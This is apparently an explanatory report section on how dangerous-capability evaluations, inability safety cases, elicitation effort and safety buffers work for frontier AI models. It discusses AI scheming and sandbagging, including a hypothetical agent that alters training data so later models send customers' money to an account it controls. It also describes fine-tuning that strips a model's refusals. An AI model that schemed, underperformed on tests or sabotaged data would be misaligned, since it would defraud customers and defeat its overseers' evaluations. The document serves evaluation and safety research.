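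How often safe models pass a test matters as well as the test's sensitivity. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence testers gain when they try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model and find none. The answer depends on how much more often dangerous models would show the behaviour than safe ones, and the same arithmetic applies to capability tests. If dangerous models pass a test 90% of the time and safe ones 10%, one failure divides the odds of danger by nine. If safe models pass 85% of the time, a failure reduces the odds by only a third. If the test is so hard that dangerous models never pass it, a failure doesn't change the odds.

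The ideal test for ruling out a capability is therefore one that a dangerous model would almost never fail, even if many safe models pass it too. Suppose an easy test misses only 1% of dangerous models, while half of the safe ones pass. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 30%, a model that fails this test has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. But the half of safe models that pass need further investigation. Easy tests also saturate sooner, and developers then have to use harder ones, which a dangerous model is more likely to fail.

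### What zero successes in many attempts can show

A developer can at least measure how often a model succeeds on the test itself. Suppose the vault model tries to open the practice safe n times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. It is conventional to reject any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. To find the largest value that survives, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

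p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For seven attempts, this gives a bound of about 35%, so a model that opens the safe a third of the time could still fail seven times in a row. For 100 attempts, the bound is about 3%. Kaur traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that lowering it to 1% takes 299 attempts with no successes.

The bound means that a model with a true success rate above 35% would have failed all seven attempts less than 5% of the time. This does not imply a 95% chance that the true rate is below 35%, because the developer needs a prior to calculate that probability.

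The attempts may not be independent. If the model misreads the dial in the same photograph every time, 100 attempts provide little more evidence than one. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks provide less evidence than 100 attempts at different tasks, because some tasks may be impossible for the model and others easy. The upper bound on the model's success rate applies only to tasks like the ones tested, with the same tools and prompts, and to a model that was trying. If the practice safe was jammed, 1,000 failed attempts would still give a bound of 0.3%, but it would have nothing to do with the model's ability.

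Even a correct upper bound on a model's success rate may not be low enough to rule out a dangerous capability. An attacker who can see whether an attempt has worked can keep trying, and with a 3% chance each time, 50 independent attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success. When attackers can retry like this, developers need either a very large number of trials or a test that gives the model many tries and counts it as capable if any of them succeeds.

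### The cyber inability argument, claim by claim

In 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, worked with GovAI on a detailed template for an inability argument. The institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls this kind of argument "the implicit argument we make" whenever capability evaluations are used to show that a system is safe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, spell out an inability argument about cyberattacks.

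Their main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The table lists the steps of the argument, from the broadest claim down to the test result.

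| Claim | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of cyberattack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring after release, with plans to revise the argument or withdraw the model | Harm may outpace monitoring; the company may not want to withdraw a product |
| The model cannot raise an attacker to the next level of skill in any of the chosen scenarios for familiar attacks | Experts identify the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
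| The model stays below set scores at finding and exploiting software flaws | "Capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string | The exercises or the scores may be poor stand-ins for real attacks |
| The exercises and scores are good stand-ins | Expert judgement, and trials with people at each level of skill | Developers may choose tasks the model does badly on; skills may combine in ways that separate scores do not show |
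| The developer ran the right kinds of test | Experts choose between automated runs, runs with a human helper, and uplift studies | Volunteers may be less determined than real attackers |
| Testers drew out as much as the attacker could | Records of their work, independent review, fine-tuning, and checks for new public techniques | Others may have better techniques or private training data |
| The model did not sandbag | Fine-tuning on successful examples, and smooth progress from one model to the next | The examples may be poor, the training may not carry over to new tasks, or abilities may jump suddenly |

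The template contains most of the five premises and shows what evidence would support each. It also shows that inability arguments need to be supplemented with safeguards. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so they add monitoring and a plan to withdraw the model. Both safeguards work less well for a model with published weights.

Some of the claims have no support. For instance, Goemans and colleagues assume that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons why testers might underestimate a model. They also treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work might assign probabilities and carry them through the argument. With seven independent claims, each 95% likely, the whole argument would have only about a 70% chance of holding.

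Another weak point is the assumption that developers can concentrate on the easiest routes to harm because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable if difficulty lies on a single scale, but a model might be useless to a data analyst, who cannot tell its good advice from its bad, and still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the template, which covers gains in an attacker's skill but not ways a model might make attacks larger or more frequent.

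The template suits models that are far from dangerous. Goemans and colleagues considered it "very unlikely" that the models of 2024 could sandbag. The AI Security Institute warned that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because small doubts about the tests, the threshold or the model's honesty are then enough to change the conclusion.

### Inability arguments about scheming

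Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, led a similar project on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) express the risk as a product of three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that its scheming will lead to an unacceptable outcome.

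Developers can use an inability argument to claim that the system cannot scheme, because it cannot work out that someone with opposing goals has power over it and then respond by biding its time, evading oversight or trying to change that person's goals. They can also argue that the system could not cause serious harm even if it did scheme and nobody tried to stop it.

Either argument starts with a map of the relevant abilities and how they depend on each other. Developers then design tasks for each ability, run them, and combine the results into a probability that the system has the dangerous capability. For this to work, the map must be complete, the tasks must be realistic and cover everything on it, and elicitation must come close to the system's best possible performance or allow a reliable estimate of it. Balesni and colleagues separate gaps in the map from gaps in the tests because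 the remedies differ. Experts can fill a gap in the map only by thinking of what it left out. If a developer has left an ability untested, it can write more tasks or show that failure on the existing tasks reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.

The argument that a system cannot scheme has an extra weakness, because similar harm may not require scheming. For example, someone could fine-tune a model to insert security flaws into software, even if the model could not have devised the plan itself.

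Balesni and colleagues apply both arguments to a hypothetical case in which an AI company uses an agent to prepare training data for other models. They assume the agent can complete tasks that take an engineer six to eight hours, a level they expected developers to reach by early 2026. The agent might alter payment details in some of the data, so that models trained on it later send customers' money to an account the agent controls. The developer cannot claim that the agent is unable to scheme, because it does well on most tests of openly visible scheming. Nor can the developer claim that it is harmless, since it succeeds about half the time when told to carry out the attack in a simulation. The developer has to rely on monitoring and human review instead.

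Mixed results rarely support an inability argument, as this example with invented numbers shows. The agent fails half of its attempts at the attack, but those failures don't help the developer show that the agent lacks the capability, because an agent that succeeds half the time is dangerous enough.

### Can evaluations set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart's objection that failures set no upper bound on a model's capabilities applies to all of these arguments, and they believe more thorough testing of the current kind will not resolve it. They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. Even on benchmarks without a sudden jump in scores, the same model often scores higher as people improve the tools around it.

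Models can also learn from material in their prompts. A model that has some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the rest from a manual an attacker gives it. A model that narrowly fails every part of the task might look safe but improve in the same way. To rule this out, testers would have to try every document an attacker might supply, including ones that do not exist yet.

A developer could reply that it only needs an upper bound for a stated actor, budget and period, not an absolute one. It might claim, for example, that no data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks will get this model to find a serious flaw in a power company's network in the next six months. Goemans and colleagues similarly define weak elicitation as elicitation that falls short of what the attacker in question could foreseeably achieve. They also describe much stronger attackers, up to states that spend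 between $10 million and $1 billion and several years on one operation.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025, it trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. This contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The result is much more informative than a test of the unmodified model, but it depends on OpenAI having been right about o3, and attackers can keep trying to improve the model indefinitely now that the weights are public.

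*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes simulated attacks of this kind as giving "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests, which slightly overstates what they show. A simulated attack shows the least that a modified model can do. Treating that result as an upper bound requires another negative claim, that real attackers will do no better than the testers did.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR set an upper bound on capabilities for the next six months. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could, in that time, speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside human control. METR took the length of task that the model could complete half the time and projected past growth forward on pessimistic assumptions, which gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation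 would stay under 20 hours, a task length it considered too short for either danger.

METR disclosed that its projection assumed no breakthrough in algorithms and no unusually large increase in computing power. It also disclosed that it relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had not suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique that would greatly improve the model's performance. Because METR's bound specifies a developer, a date and a number, others can later check it, which they can't do with a bare statement that a model is below a threshold.

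The reply works best for a model that stays on the developer's servers, against attackers with little money or skill. A developer can give its own testers more time, better tools and a helpful-only model, and if they still fall well short, it is reasonable to conclude that a data analyst will too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning, so the disagreement about misuse is mainly over whether testers do enough work. Even here, the bound needs a short expiry date, because the attacker's $1,000 buys more each year, partly as a result of other AI models now being able to help build the tools.

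The reply is much weaker against a state, since a company that tests for a few weeks cannot claim to match years of work by a government with secret data. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses most of its advantage, so the bound is only as good as the company's security. The reply fails for a model acting on its own, because the testers would need to know everything the model could do, which is the absolute bound the developer had hoped to avoid.

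## How much can a test miss when the model is not pushed hard enough?

A tester who puts too little work into eliciting a model's capabilities will underestimate them. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance the tester obtained and the best that a relevant actor could obtain from the same model. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible performance. Researchers can measure part of it by retesting a model with more effort and comparing the scores. The extra effort barely changes some scores and raises others from almost zero to full marks.

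### What testers do to raise a score

Testers usually deal with refusals first, since a model scores zero on any question it refuses, even one it could have answered. Wallace and colleagues made a helpful-only version of OpenAI's gpt-oss by briefly training it further, with rewards for answering unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. The released version had scored 0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After the extra round and some training in biology, the model did better than human experts on the same questions. Removing refusals this way takes little computing power, but the developer then has to guard a version of the model that will help with anything. The step isn't always needed. OpenAI's o3 refused only 0.7% of the cybersecurity tasks, so its testers used the ordinary version.

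A model can fail a test because the prompt didn't make the task clear, and a better prompt can correct this. In Google's Project Naptime, Glazunov and Brand (2024) noticed that the prompt never told models they had to exploit a flaw in the program. When they added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts. Improving prompts takes staff time. It can also take more computing time, because a model prompted to reason step by step writes much longer answers.

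Tools and scaffolding make up for things a model does badly unaided, such as exact arithmetic or keeping track of a long task. Naptime supplied a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. Building them takes skilled engineers, and a poor scaffold can make a model perform worse. In 2024 METR tried two popular open-source agent programs and found that both did noticeably worse than its own very simple one, using the same model.

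More computing time helps a model that would otherwise run out of it before finishing, and repeated attempts help one that fails by chance or picks a bad approach. Every run costs the tester money, and extra attempts are most useful when someone can tell which ones worked. A burglar opening a safe can tell immediately, but an amateur growing a bacterium may have to wait days.

The last and most laborious step is fine-tuning, or further training on material from the relevant field. It corrects for the model's unfamiliarity with tools and formats, and it may bring out an ability that the model is withholding on purpose. Testers need access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, as well as good examples, which often only experts can write. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new things, so a high score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. That hardly matters if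 the attackers testers are worried about could do the same training.

### Counting refusals as successes

A developer without a helpful-only version can adjust the score for refusals instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a raw score for each of four biology tests and a second score that counts every refusal as a right answer, including replies that avoid part of the question for safety reasons.

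| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as right | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The correction changes the result only on the test of tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. This test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 right answers. Astra therefore refused 16 questions and got 6 wrong. A developer using the raw score would have placed Astra well below the threshold.

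We can't tell from these figures how Astra would have done if it had answered everything. It needed 48 right answers to reach 80%, so it would have had to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. If it had guessed among the four options, it would have got about 4 of them right, for a total of 70%. If it had been as accurate as it was on the questions it answered, it would have scored 86%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, calculates scores in this last way by leaving out refused questions, which assumes that they are no easier or harder than the rest. OpenAI avoids that assumption by counting them all as right. The resulting figure is probably too high, but that is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a capability.

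The 90% is an upper bound on what Astra would score without refusals, provided OpenAI's detectors caught every one. It still counts the 6 wrong answers as wrong, even if Astra would have got them right with a better prompt or a web search. This limitation matters more on the test of published protocols, where Astra stayed under the threshold even after the correction. About ten more right answers out of 108 would have taken it over, and the correction doesn't show whether Astra would have got them with better tools.

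The method also makes little sense for long tasks, because it would count a refusal as a finished design. For the harder biology tests tied to its Critical threshold, OpenAI also reports results from a helpful-only version. In predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, the released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. In predicting which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. The two versions did about equally well, so refusals do not explain these failures. Since either version can score higher, it is sensible to test both and keep the better result.

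Both versions scored 0% on an older test of protein binding, which OpenAI is now retiring, while the company's previous model had scored 7.6%. When a newer model does worse than its predecessor, a tester should suspect that something other than a lack of ability lowered its score.

### What better tools and training added to early models

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put many kinds of improvement on one scale. They define the "compute-equivalent gain" of an improvement as C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the improved model and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that matches its score without the improvement. For example, Toolformer was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as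 much computing power to train, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. The tools therefore gave a gain of more than 20 on those tests.

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues surveyed helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Taken at face value, one cheap improvement could outweigh the fourfold rise in effective compute that used to trigger a full new assessment at Anthropic. But the gains are often narrow. The training that turned GPT-3 into an assistant improved its ability to follow instructions by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but it gave no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They also did not know how large the combined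 gain from several improvements would be.

In 2024, METR ran an experiment with 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server, writing a small web service or looking up an answer. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions completed 5% of them. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% with the same kind of simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

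METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. The first gain is probably exaggerated, because METR had spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work. The second may be too low, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service and few of the tasks involved dangerous skills, where developers may have left more room for improvement.

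I think different starting points explain most of the apparent contradiction between Naptime and METR. In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 100%, even though it was also a well-trained model.

METR's simplest scaffold already let the model reason and run commands, while the original cyber test required a single answer with no reasoning.

Glazunov and Brand also gave GPT-4 Turbo 20 tries with the original prompt, and it scored only 0.20 on the buffer overflows, compared with 0.71 on one try with the tools. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools, scoring 0.21 over 20 tries with them and 0.19 without. A model needs some skill before it can use a debugger, so a scaffold that doesn't help this year's model may greatly improve the performance of next year's.

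On a second set of tasks, which involved crashing a program by corrupting its memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Part of that rise came from more reliable crash detection rather than elicitation, since this change alone doubled the single-try score to 0.32 with the same model and prompt. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. After they removed it, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

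### How scores rise with computing time

Recent models can work on a problem for hours, so a limit on computing time now affects results more than it used to. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. Each model ran every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, it learned whether each answer was right. When its working memory filled up, it summarized its progress and carried on.

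| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

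Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already allow generous token limits on them. HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, but hundreds of times more tokens still made no real difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

Performance on cyber tasks rose more with higher token limits. AISI ran ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at that limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in an earlier round of tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of points.

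AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best recent models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. In AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped each attempt at 10 million would have recorded only failures, however many times they repeated the test.

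Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a token limit that was harmless in 2024 may now hide a lot of a model's capability. The limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI's trend line for the past year's models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

These figures may overstate what some attackers could get. In the cyber runs, the model received confirmation when it succeeded, which is realistic for someone attacking a copy of a program at home but less so for someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback on which were right and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3 is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, and a real user might not know which one to trust. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores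 fell on most benchmarks.

The benefit of spending more also depends on the kind of task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, an attacking benchmark, rose with spending, but more expensive runs were not meaningfully better on BOTS v1, a defensive one. On attacking tasks, extra spending typically lets the model explore more and gives it more chances to recover from a mistake.

### What fine-tuning added

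OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is among the most thorough published attempts to raise a model's dangerous abilities by training. In biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on public and private data sets and had it practice finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. They also trained it to search the web better. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because it stopped refusing and could browse. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model on each multiple-choice question did not help.

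In cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, but its score on professional-level ones hardly changed. They also trained it on a stronger model's successful runs and had it choose the best of several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points. Based on the observed success rate, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of them.

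Their explanation is that gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent, so training on cyber exercises added little. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports a larger gain for another company's model, Qwen3-14B. Fine-tuning raised its first-try success rate on a set of cyber exercises from 2.0% to 7.7%. Perhaps Qwen3-14B gained more because it had less agent training beforehand.

The remaining failures of gpt-oss are harder to interpret. It wasted time on slow commands, dropped promising approaches and gave up too soon. Wallace and colleagues attributed these failures to limits in its general ability as an agent, but METR's guidelines list giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. If that classification is right for this model, the elicitation was incomplete. Wallace and colleagues had trained the model against such failures without eliminating them, which supports their interpretation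 but does not prove it.

Fine-tuning can also fail to elicit a capability that the model has. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do a task best by a method no human would use, so training it to imitate people holds it back. The model may also need more examples than the testers have. A poor result after fine-tuning, like a poor result on the original test, may therefore mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to elicit it.

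### How much effort published tests report

Academic studies often test models weaker than the best available and don't report how they tested them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models in each paper with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

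The median paper was 10.45 points behind on this index. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months later. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. However, most papers do not give a testing date, so the researchers had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates inflate the main figure or authors who report dates also choose better models.

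Their findings on disclosure don't depend on those estimates. Among papers on models with an adjustable reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on or off. About half of all abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with stronger models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions were wrong. They also didn't study developers' dangerous-capability evaluations, which normally use the newest model. The audit is mainly a warning here to anyone who cites an academic paper as evidence that AI cannot do something.

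### When can a tester stop?

Further improvement is always possible, so testers have to stop at some point, sometimes because they run out of time. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 model and was still finding failures it thought it could fix. Small changes to the scaffold had already raised the score substantially, so METR declined to put an upper limit on what the model could do.

One proposal is for testers to match the effort they would expect from a malicious actor. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in their skill with models, knowledge of the field and computing power, and testers can vary their own effort in the same ways. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an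 attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

Testers can match an attacker's budget and still fall short in other ways. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training dataset was small and had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and that their scaffolds were basic. If there are many attackers, one of them may also find a trick that the testers missed, even if the testers matched the typical attacker. For example, if each of 100 groups independently has a 1% chance of finding such a trick, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and that group may publish it.

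Another proposal is to keep adding effort until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. This needn't be expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a cyber run cost about $10 on average, so five runs at each of 71 exercises would cost roughly $3,600. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also describe a way to choose a limit by cost per success, or total spending divided by the number of successes. This figure falls as a higher limit lets more runs succeed, then rises once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that would fail anyway. Stopping where the figure is lowest is economical, but a higher limit might still produce a rare, expensive success, and for a severe threat one success could be enough.

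A flat curve may also reflect the method of testing. METR's agents in 2024 had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, a hundredth of what newer models can use. In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo levelled off at 0.32 on the corrected memory tasks with only the original prompt, but reached 0.55 with tools. McFadyen and colleagues found that telling models which answers were right raised some plateaus substantially. So a plateau shows that more of the same effort won't help much, and testers still have to try other kinds. Statistical stopping rules don't solve this. AISI's optstop tool ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, but even a precise estimate understates a model's ability if the elicitation was poor.

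The remaining proposal is for testers to document how they tried to get the best performance from the model, so that others can judge their effort. AISI has its researchers follow a checklist and report which techniques failed as well as which worked. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for academic papers. METR proposes that testers explain each failed run and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

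Documentation alone doesn't raise a score, and a reviewer may miss the same trick the tester missed. Full disclosure could also help attackers, which is why Wallace and colleagues only outlined their training. METR adds another check, in which a second team tries to beat the first team's result. If the second team gains 20 points in two weeks, the first team stopped too early. If it uses different methods and gains almost nothing, the score is more trustworthy, and the developer has some basis for deciding how large a safety buffer to leave for improvements that neither team found.

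## How do safety buffers and early-warning thresholds work?

If a developer can't tell how much its tests have missed, it can test for something easier than the dangerous capability, as in the padlock example. A model that can't open a padlock is probably a long way from opening a vault, so a modest error in the test won't change the conclusion.

Two companies have used tests like this for AI research. In 2024 Anthropic considered a model unable to automate its researchers' work if the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take people several hours each. These tasks cover only a small part of what AI researchers do, so the company considers a model with a low score unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

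### How large must the buffer be?

A model can score just under the alarm and still end up over the capability threshold. The buffer has to cover three ways this can happen:

- Progress before the next test. The developer keeps training and may release a stronger version before anyone tests again.
- Later gains in elicitation. Users find better prompts and tools, or someone steals the model and trains it further.
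- Measurement error. The model was already closer to the threshold than its score suggested, perhaps because some tasks were faulty.

None of these allowances covers sandbagging.

To combine these allowances, a developer needs a common unit. Anthropic's 2023 policy used effective compute, defined as roughly the computing power needed to train a model without any improvements in technique. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds a method that gets the same result with half as much, its new model has four times the effective compute of the old one. Anthropic estimated effective compute by tracking how capabilities rose with scale, using measures such as how well a model predicted text it had not seen.

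In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic tied its unit, effective compute, more closely to dangerous skills. A model's effective compute had risen by a factor of K if its performance on relevant tasks had improved as much as it would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on data from fields such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and warned that it might replace the unit altogether.

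Allowances for effective compute are ratios, so they multiply. Suppose a model's effective compute may grow 4 times between tests, and users can later gain another 3 times. The buffer must then be at least 4 × 3 = 12 times. If the test might also understate the model by a factor of 1.5, the buffer must be at least 18 times. A developer with a buffer of 6 times has 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times left after the growth between tests, so a later gain of more than 1.5 times would take the model over the threshold.

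This is the worst case, in which a model scores just under the alarm and the developer releases a version with almost four times the effective compute without testing it. If the developer tests the exact version it releases, the whole buffer of 6 remains for later gains and errors. Testing more often also helps. If the developer tested at every doubling of effective compute, the same buffer would leave room for a threefold gain.

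A threefold allowance for later gains is not pessimistic, because most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain would raise the required buffer from 12 to 20.

### The numbers Anthropic used

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a buffer of sixfold effective compute, larger than the testing interval, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

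That leaves little margin for anything else. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that it would find it had tested a released model too weakly and the model could pass the tests after all. It would then stop supplying the model to new customers, but expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. In the worst case, the spare factor of 1.5 would have to cover both the training during tests and the weak elicitation.

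These numbers can be checked against a later estimate. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew by an average of about 35 times a year from 2018 to early 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training, the last of which was an informal guess. At 3 times a year, three months of improvements after training multiply effective compute by about 1.3. Combined with the fourfold interval, this comes to 5.3, just inside the buffer of 6. Six months of improvements multiply it by about 1.7, which brings the total to 6.9 and exceeds the buffer.

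Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, whose size it could not set with confidence, and relied instead on realistic elicitation and informal forecasts.

The old number was less precise than it looked. A developer can't know that a test raises the alarm at one sixth of the dangerous level without knowing how much effective compute a dangerous model would have, and no one had such a model to measure. But a published number lets outsiders do the kind of check in the paragraphs above, which they can't do with an informal forecast they never see. Version 3.4, the current policy, has no interval in effective compute and no numerical buffer, although Anthropic concedes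 that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated research may be sensible.

A buffer fixed in effective compute also lasts for less time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, models cross a sixfold buffer in about six months. In 2024 Anthropic set one of its thresholds for AI research at two years of progress in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold growth. At that rate, models would cross the same buffer in about three months, at a time when the developer would probably need longer to prepare.

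### What if an ability appears suddenly?

The multiplication works only if each increase in effective compute brings a model closer to the dangerous ability by a predictable amount. If the ability improves suddenly, a model could fail the padlock test and then open the vault after its effective compute doubles, and a buffer of 12 would give no warning.

Some jumps come from how testers count success. Suppose opening the vault takes 20 steps, the model has the same chance of completing each one, and a single mistake ruins the attempt.

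| Chance of completing each step | Chance of opening the vault |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model's skill at each step rises steadily, but a developer who counts only opened vaults sees almost no successes at first and then a rapid rise. Scoring each step would give an earlier warning.

Other jumps come from new methods, such as Project Naptime's tools, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores without any change to its training compute. Evaluators cannot predict these jumps from past scores.

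Progress is also uneven across skills. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro, its November 2025 model, solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It scored roughly twice as high as they did on two machine-learning research tasks and about the same on the others tested. It showed no significant improvement in troubleshooting virology experiments or in manipulating people. The company could not have used a single measure of general progress to predict which of these skills was about to improve.

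Anthropic has published little to suggest that it can predict jumps in capability. In 2023 it promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training, including the chance that the model would need the next level of safeguards, but it used the forecasts only to inform its leaders. A year later it still described such forecasts as informal and the underlying questions as open research problems.

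A developer that cannot predict jumps can at least test more often. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer. If a model turned out to have already passed the next level during training, staff would immediately lock down the weights, and the chief executive and head of security would help decide whether to delete them.

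### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) began with a similar system. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It wanted an "adequate safety buffer" but gave no number. By the arithmetic above, the buffer had to be at least sixfold to cover the growth between tests, and 18-fold to also cover a later threefold gain.

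In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the term "alert threshold" and dropped the fixed intervals from its main text. It intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in ability.

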